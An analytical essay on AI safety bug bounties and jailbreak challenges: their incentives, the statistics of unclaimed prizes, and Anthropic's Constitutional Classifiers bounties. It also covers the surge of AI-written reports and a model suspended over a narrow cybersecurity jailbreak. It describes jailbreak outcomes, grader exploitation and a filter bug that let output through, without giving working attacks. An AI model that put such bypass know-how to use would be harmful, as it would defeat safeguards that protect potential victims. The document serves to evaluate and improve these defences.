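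A bounty tests a system only if enough capable people try to break it. Entrants are paid only if they win, so a sensible entrant does work worth no more than the prize multiplied by her chance of winning. Only one person can win a first-success prize, so the entrants' chances add up to the chance that anyone wins. The total work of sensible entrants is therefore worth at most the prize multiplied by that chance. If the prize is $50,000 and there is a 20% chance that anyone wins, the limit is $10,000. An unclaimed prize may then mean that $10,000 of work failed to break the system, or less if few people entered. Entrants who take part for fun may do more.

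OpenAI's rules weaken the inference further. The company may have rejected the person most likely to succeed. Someone with a working jailbreak may refuse to sign the non-disclosure agreement or wait for a higher price. Because the reward was fixed, there is also no way to tell whether $60,000 would have produced a claim.

A claimed reward is more informative, because it suggests that at least one person could find the flaw for less than the prize. But that is the cost of discovering the flaw, and if the method leaks, the next person may be able to use it for free.

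The cost of breaking one service matters even less for voice fraud and sexual deepfakes. A $50,000 reward for defeating a consent check could go unclaimed for a year while fraudsters used a downloaded model with no such check.

### How reports respond to larger rewards

In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The number of bugs rose by about 13 a month, or 37%. The researchers could not establish that the larger rewards caused this overall rise. They had better evidence that the rewards caused a rise in the most valuable bugs, because such bugs did not become significantly more common in two Google programmes that kept their old rewards.

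They also calculated elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means bugs increase in proportion to rewards. Exceptionally good reports rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month while their average reward rose by 157%, an elasticity of 1.34. High-severity bugs rose by only 55% while their average reward rose by 230%, an elasticity of 0.24. The estimate for bugs in the most important systems was 7.24, but there were so few of these bugs that the plausible range was about 2 to 32.

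The larger rewards didn't attract more newcomers overall, but a few of the newcomers were unusually productive. Established researchers also found more of the valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to larger rewards, while people who come across a bug by chance only need enough money to make reporting it worthwhile.

In a deepfake bounty program, a modest payment might persuade an ordinary user to report a prompt that accidentally produced a nude image of a real person. The reward for a reliable way around a consent check might have to be large enough to interest professionals.

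OpenAI's larger prize may attract a few more specialists in the same way. But Google's programme pays for many different bugs, while OpenAI's pays for one very demanding result. The Google study also ends before AI tools for finding bugs became common.

### What a flaw is worth to a criminal

Criminals may earn far more from a flaw than a bounty pays. Suppose a gang could use a flaw in a voice-cloning service's consent check to carry out 100 frauds, with a profit of $3,000 each. Together the frauds would earn $300,000, which is 40 times the maximum bounty in OpenAI's safety programme. But if 70 of them would have succeeded with another tool, the flaw adds only $90,000, and less if the company closes it after the first few frauds.

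A bounty can attract reports even if it pays less than a criminal could earn from the flaw. Most researchers wouldn't sell to a gang, and anyone willing to sell has to find a buyer, prove that the flaw works without giving it away, and risk prosecution. The bounty mainly has to be worth an honest person's time. A fraudster who is already making money from the flaw is unlikely to give it up for a bounty, though he might use it for a month and then try to collect the bounty as well.

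A flaw's market value is a poor measure of harm done for reasons other than profit. A man who makes a sexual image of a colleague may earn nothing from it, so a flaw that lets him do so could sell for little despite the harm to her. The same problem applies to biological misuse, since a terrorist isn't looking for profit.

Google offers $1.5 million for a way to take lasting control of the security chip in its Pixel phones without any action by the owner, according to *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026). That is 30 times OpenAI's reward for a universal biology jailbreak, although a biological attack could do far more damage than a hacked phone. Part of the reason may be that spies and criminals will pay a lot for access to phones, while few people would buy a biology jailbreak.

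### AI-written reports in 2026

AI has made reports easy to write, but companies still have to check them. At Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's safety programme, submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026. Most were false alarms or poor work, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports, of which 150 are valid, and an engineer spends an hour checking each report at a cost of $100. Checking then costs about $670 per valid report. If the programme also receives 3,000 invalid AI-generated reports, the cost rises to about $2,670 per valid report, which is more than many rewards.

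Several organisers closed or restricted their programmes. The free data-transfer tool curl ended its bounty on 1 February, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April. GitHub, which hosts software projects, divided its bounty into public and private schemes in July, as Hale reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

In March, Google began to require stronger proof for some reports about its open-source software and dropped rewards for certain minor flaws (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). These stricter rules weren't enough, and from 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty programme. Google explained that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its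 open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in early 2027.

In its other programmes, Google cut the base reward for memory flaws in its Chrome browser to $500 and asked for short reports with proof that its staff could reproduce. It raised the top rewards for Android, partly to direct people towards flaws that AI has trouble finding. Paganini reports that Google still expected to pay more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

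AI-assisted reports have improved at some projects. Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI use. But 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Ending curl's bounty payments may have discouraged people who hoped for easy money. But more than 20 other projects reported similar trends in Stenberg's informal poll, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

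More valid reports also mean more rewards. Zorz (2026) reports in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* that payouts through HackerOne, another bounty platform, rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. The chief executive, Kara Sprague, expects it to become harder to earn money from routine findings as automated tools make them easier to find.

AI changes the entrant's calculation by reducing the hours an entry takes. If the specialist needed only ten hours, her time would cost $1,500, and a 20% chance of winning even the old $25,000 prize would give her an expected gain of $3,500. But her rivals would also save time, so more of them would enter and her chance of winning would fall.

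Misuse bounties can screen out invented reports more easily than many security programmes can. Software can test a claimed universal jailbreak on the fixed questions, or test a claimed way to bypass a consent check using recordings of actors who agreed to the test. Experts then need to examine only the attempts that appear to work.

A large number of genuine findings could be hard to manage. If a company paid $500 for every prompt that produced a forbidden image, an entrant could use AI to reword one successful prompt 1,000 times and claim $500,000. The company could avoid this by paying once for each method and capping the programme's total payout.

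## What a bounty result shows and does not show

The published result of a bounty or challenge is usually a count, such as 14,448 jailbreaks or none. Its meaning depends on how hard people tried, what the organisers counted as a success and how closely the test resembled real misuse.

### Choosing the denominator

The 14,448 confirmed jailbreaks in Gray Swan's Visual Vulnerabilities challenge were 35% of submissions but about 7.5% of conversational turns. Entrants presumably submitted an attempt when they thought it had worked, so the 35% mostly measures how often the judges agreed with them. Croft describes the 7.5% as about one success in every 13 tries, but it is a rate per message.

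Neither figure is the chance that a conversation produces a jailbreak, because a conversation can contain several turns. If every conversation had lasted five turns and produced at most one jailbreak, the rate per conversation would have been about 37%. The figures also don't give the share of people who could succeed, since a few experts could account for most of the jailbreaks. A company that wants its model to look secure will prefer to divide by turns, while a firm that sells security testing may prefer to divide by submissions.

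### Repeated attempts

At the 1.09% failure rate in OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 Sunburst, the probability that 100 independent attempts produce at least one unsafe image is:

1 − (1 − 0.0109)¹⁰⁰ = 67%

Real attempts are not independent. The 1.09% is an average over many prompts, some of which probably work far more often than others. If a tenth of prompts succeeded 10.9% of the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 1.09%, but someone who picked one prompt at random and repeated it 100 times would have only about a 10% chance of succeeding even once.

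Someone who rewords the request after each refusal may have a better than 67% chance of success, because refusals reveal what the filter blocks. The developer can lower the chance by limiting attempts. If it suspended every account after ten attempts, the formula would give about 10% per account. OpenAI cautions that its findings apply to a fixed set of test prompts and to the safeguards as configured for the test, so they don't measure what a persistent user could achieve.

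### What zero failures means

A test with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. For a test of n cases and a failure rate p, that means:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 30 clean cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. With 3,000, the limit falls to 0.1%.

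Images 2.5's clean extremism score, probably based on 39 prompts, is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 7% on similar prompts. The perfect recall of GPT-4o's voice classifier is just as hard to interpret without knowing how many deviations the test included. The classifier could miss one deviation in ten and still catch all 30 in a test, or miss one in 1,000 and still catch all 3,000.

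The 3/n rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of what the system will face. That assumption is reasonable for accidents, such as a model imitating a user without being asked, but poor for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for cases the test left out.

The rule is also misleading when applied to the number of attempts in a bounty. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it, and nearly every later attempt will succeed. A bounty is better for finding out whether such a jailbreak exists and how long people take to find it.

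### Interpreting an unclaimed prize

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much reassurance an unclaimed prize should give. Suppose that before a bounty, a developer believes there is an 80% chance that its safeguards have a serious flaw. If d is the chance that the bounty would find an existing flaw, then after an unsuccessful search:

chance of a flaw = 0.8 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.8 × (1 − d) + 0.2]

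The calculation is easier to follow with 100 such systems, of which 80 have a flaw and 20 don't:

| Chance that the bounty finds an existing flaw | Flawed systems it misses | Sound systems | Chance of a flaw when nobody finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 20 | 78% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 90% | 8 | 20 | 29% |

A weak search barely changes the developer's estimate, and even a very good one leaves a substantial risk.

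Low pay, few entrants, a narrow scope and successes that nobody reports all reduce the detection chance.

Outsiders often can't tell whether anyone has claimed the prize. OpenAI announced its $50,000 biology reward without publishing any results from the bounty that preceded it.

A developer could estimate how likely entrants are to find a flaw by leaving some known flaws in a test version and counting how many they find. It could also have different people search the same system and compare their results, as Anthropic has done for some of its filters.

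### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic calls these filters Constitutional Classifiers. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained the filters on those examples to check requests and answers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first bounty on these filters. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without safety training. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. For most of the programme, participants could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

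Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the bounty lasted two months and that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. That figure is cautious compared with Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of 4,720 hours, which had a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that their estimate depends on self-reported hours and may be too high.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none had more than five when the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. Reporting only that no one found a universal jailbreak would give a very different impression of the bounty than reporting only the $95,000.

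The filters achieved this result partly by blocking much harmless use, which the test did not penalize. They would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, so the test provides little evidence about any version that customers would tolerate.

The questions and the grading also affected the outcome. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points through volume. Some apparent successes were therefore less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

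One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the output filter had flagged the output. Anthropic did not count it against the filters. But for a developer deciding whether to release a product, it was still a failure, because an attacker could exploit the error regardless of which component caused it.

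### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On 5 February the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to succeed on all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out anyone who did not pass it.

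Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, which needed parts of an answer supplied in advance and substantial changes for some questions. The other two used methods that weren't general enough to qualify. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised.

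If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have truthfully announced that hundreds of people had failed. In the first bounty, by contrast, a similar amount of work produced no universal jailbreak. The two tests had different questions, entrants and grading, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

On the day the demonstration began, Anthropic reported that updated filters had reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. This average measures how well the filters handle typical attacks, but it takes only one of the 339 participants to find a universal jailbreak.

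The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in a live product it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of submissions to the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome with a corrected grader. That share is small, but only four entrants won, so the company regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

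### Later rounds

In May 2025, Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty of up to $25,000 on filters it had not yet deployed (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a continuing programme that pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. Entrants get free access to the latest model with its current filters, but they may not disclose their findings without permission, even after Anthropic fixes the flaw.

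*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the filters. It defines a high-risk flaw as a method that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
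| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Final version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary queries, so its results are much better evidence about a usable product than those of the first bounty. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it substantially more robust than the original system, but the counts alone are too small to establish that. If the final version had the same flaw rate as the oldest one in the table, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk flaws, with a 12% chance of finding one or none and about a 32% chance of finding no method that answered all eight questions.

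These calculations assume that queries were equally productive in every round. Anthropic raised the rewards and gave entrants practice questions before the last two rounds, so entrants may have searched more effectively in those rounds. That would make the low count for the final version somewhat more impressive.

The third version shows that a bounty can miss jailbreaks, so an unclaimed prize does not prove that a system is secure. Its entrants found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

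Automated testing has since found more of the jailbreaks that human entrants miss. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports that people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on one biology bounty and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. Anthropic's automated tester, Anvil, found more serious jailbreaks than people had in 23 of 24 biology comparisons and matched them in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that Anvil took no more than 48 hours. Attackers can also build automated tools, so a prize that went unclaimed in 2025, when only humans tried to win it, offers less reassurance now.

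A bounty cannot reveal faults that lie outside the system it tests. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A bounty entrant attacking the filtered model could not have discovered that.

### What carries over to voices and images

Some lessons from these tests apply to any medium. Software around a filter can fail even when the filter works, and a low attack success rate means little if the filter also refuses many harmless requests. Results about dangerous instructions should carry over fairly well to spoken requests, since GPT-4o refused those almost as reliably as written ones.

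The focus on universal jailbreaks doesn't carry over to transcription, speech and image models, as a simple model by Sharma and colleagues helps to show. They treat a weapons project as a series of steps and assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, a figure based on their most successful entrant. An attacker who needs ten detailed answers would have a 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, chance of getting them all. With the same odds, a man who needs only one sexual image of a colleague would have a 60% chance of getting it.

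Monitoring is also less effective against someone who needs only one output. The entrants who found high-risk flaws in the later versions typically spent 30 hours or more on each, and a real attacker who searched that long would probably set off many alarms. But someone who gets a nude image on the third try may leave no pattern to investigate.

A bounty result for one product can apply to another if they share a component. If the same language model checks prompts for a chatbot and an image generator, a method that defeats it in the chatbot is a good reason to test the image generator immediately. If testers find no such method in the chatbot, that is much weaker evidence that the image generator is safe, because attackers can also use uploaded photographs, which a text test does not cover.

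For a voice or image service, the most useful results would be how many volunteers' voices or faces a method worked on, how many attempts each success took, and how many entrants succeeded within an hour. If 30 of 100 ordinary users could turn a volunteer's photograph into a nude image in 20 minutes, the developer would have an urgent problem even if none of their methods worked on every photograph.

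### From a finding to a decision

The right response to a finding depends on how much harm the flaw could do before the developer fixes it and whether the developer can fix it after release.

| Response | When a finding justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaw while the service stays open | The fix is quick and little harm is likely in the meantime | A consent check accepts a few mismatched voices |
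| Narrow the access | A fix will take time, but most of the risk comes from certain users or features | A service stops letting unvetted customers clone voices |
| Delay the release | Testers find a serious flaw before launch, especially in a model whose weights the developer plans to publish | Testers can easily retrain an image editor to make sexual images of real people |
| Withdraw the service | People are suffering serious harm and narrower measures can't stop it | An editor undresses people on request and its filters can't reliably tell which pictures to block |

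In 2026, Anthropic withdrew, repaired and re-released Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, within a month. At the model's launch on 9 June, Anthropic reported that an outside bounty on its cybersecurity safeguards had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. It also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief test.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

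The bounty result is consistent with the Amazon report, because the bounty was for universal jailbreaks and the researchers had found a narrow one. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. It also trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but causes more false alarms in routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

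Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that one narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its comparison with weaker models is still a good argument, because attackers would have kept the demonstrated ability even if Fable 5 had been withdrawn.

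Other disputes about Fable 5 also depended on definitions. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security company 0DIN found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on the model's first day, down from 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Those numbers are compatible with nobody having claimed the prize for a universal jailbreak. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, describes another claimed bypass that Anthropic rejected because some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources.

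Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale to make such arguments easier to settle. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak gives attackers beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores.

The draft covers only cybersecurity and would work badly for voices and images. A flaw that let users make a sexual image of anyone could get the lowest rating, because downloadable models can already do that. A method that worked only on one woman's photographs would get no points for breadth, although it could do her lasting harm. A scale for these models would have to consider the harm to a single victim and how many more people could cause it through a popular, easy-to-use service.

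### Should release depend on a bounty?

A developer could promise not to release a model until it has passed a bounty. This would give outsiders a chance to stop a dangerous launch, and the developer would have to define failure before knowing the results. The promise would be especially valuable for ordinary voice fraud and sexual deepfakes, for which OpenAI's and Google's frameworks set no release threshold.

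The main objection is that a company can make a bounty easy to pass. It controls the prize, the scope, the entry requirements and the length of the test, all of which affect the chance of finding a flaw. If a test had a 10% chance of finding an existing flaw, passing it would reduce an 80% risk of one only to about 78%, but the company could still advertise that its model had passed. An independent body could set minimum terms, though it would need enough expertise to know which terms matter.

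A bounty can also leave little time to fix flaws reported near its end. Anthropic's bounty on undeployed filters ended on 18 May 2025, and the company opened a new one on Claude Opus 4 four days later. Late reports are a real possibility, since all the winners of the February demonstration succeeded in its last two days. A longer test would delay the model for honest users, including people who need a synthetic voice to speak.

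A requirement that nobody find any jailbreak would also be unworkable, since determined testers nearly always find one. The requirement would have to cover only severe jailbreaks, such as one that lets an ordinary user clone a stranger's voice within an hour.

A serious finding should be enough to delay a release until the developer has fixed the flaw and testers have tried again. An unclaimed prize should count only as supporting evidence, alongside expert red-teaming, automated attacks and measured error rates. For a hosted service, the developer can continue the bounty after launch and act on what people find. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it has to run the bounty before doing so.
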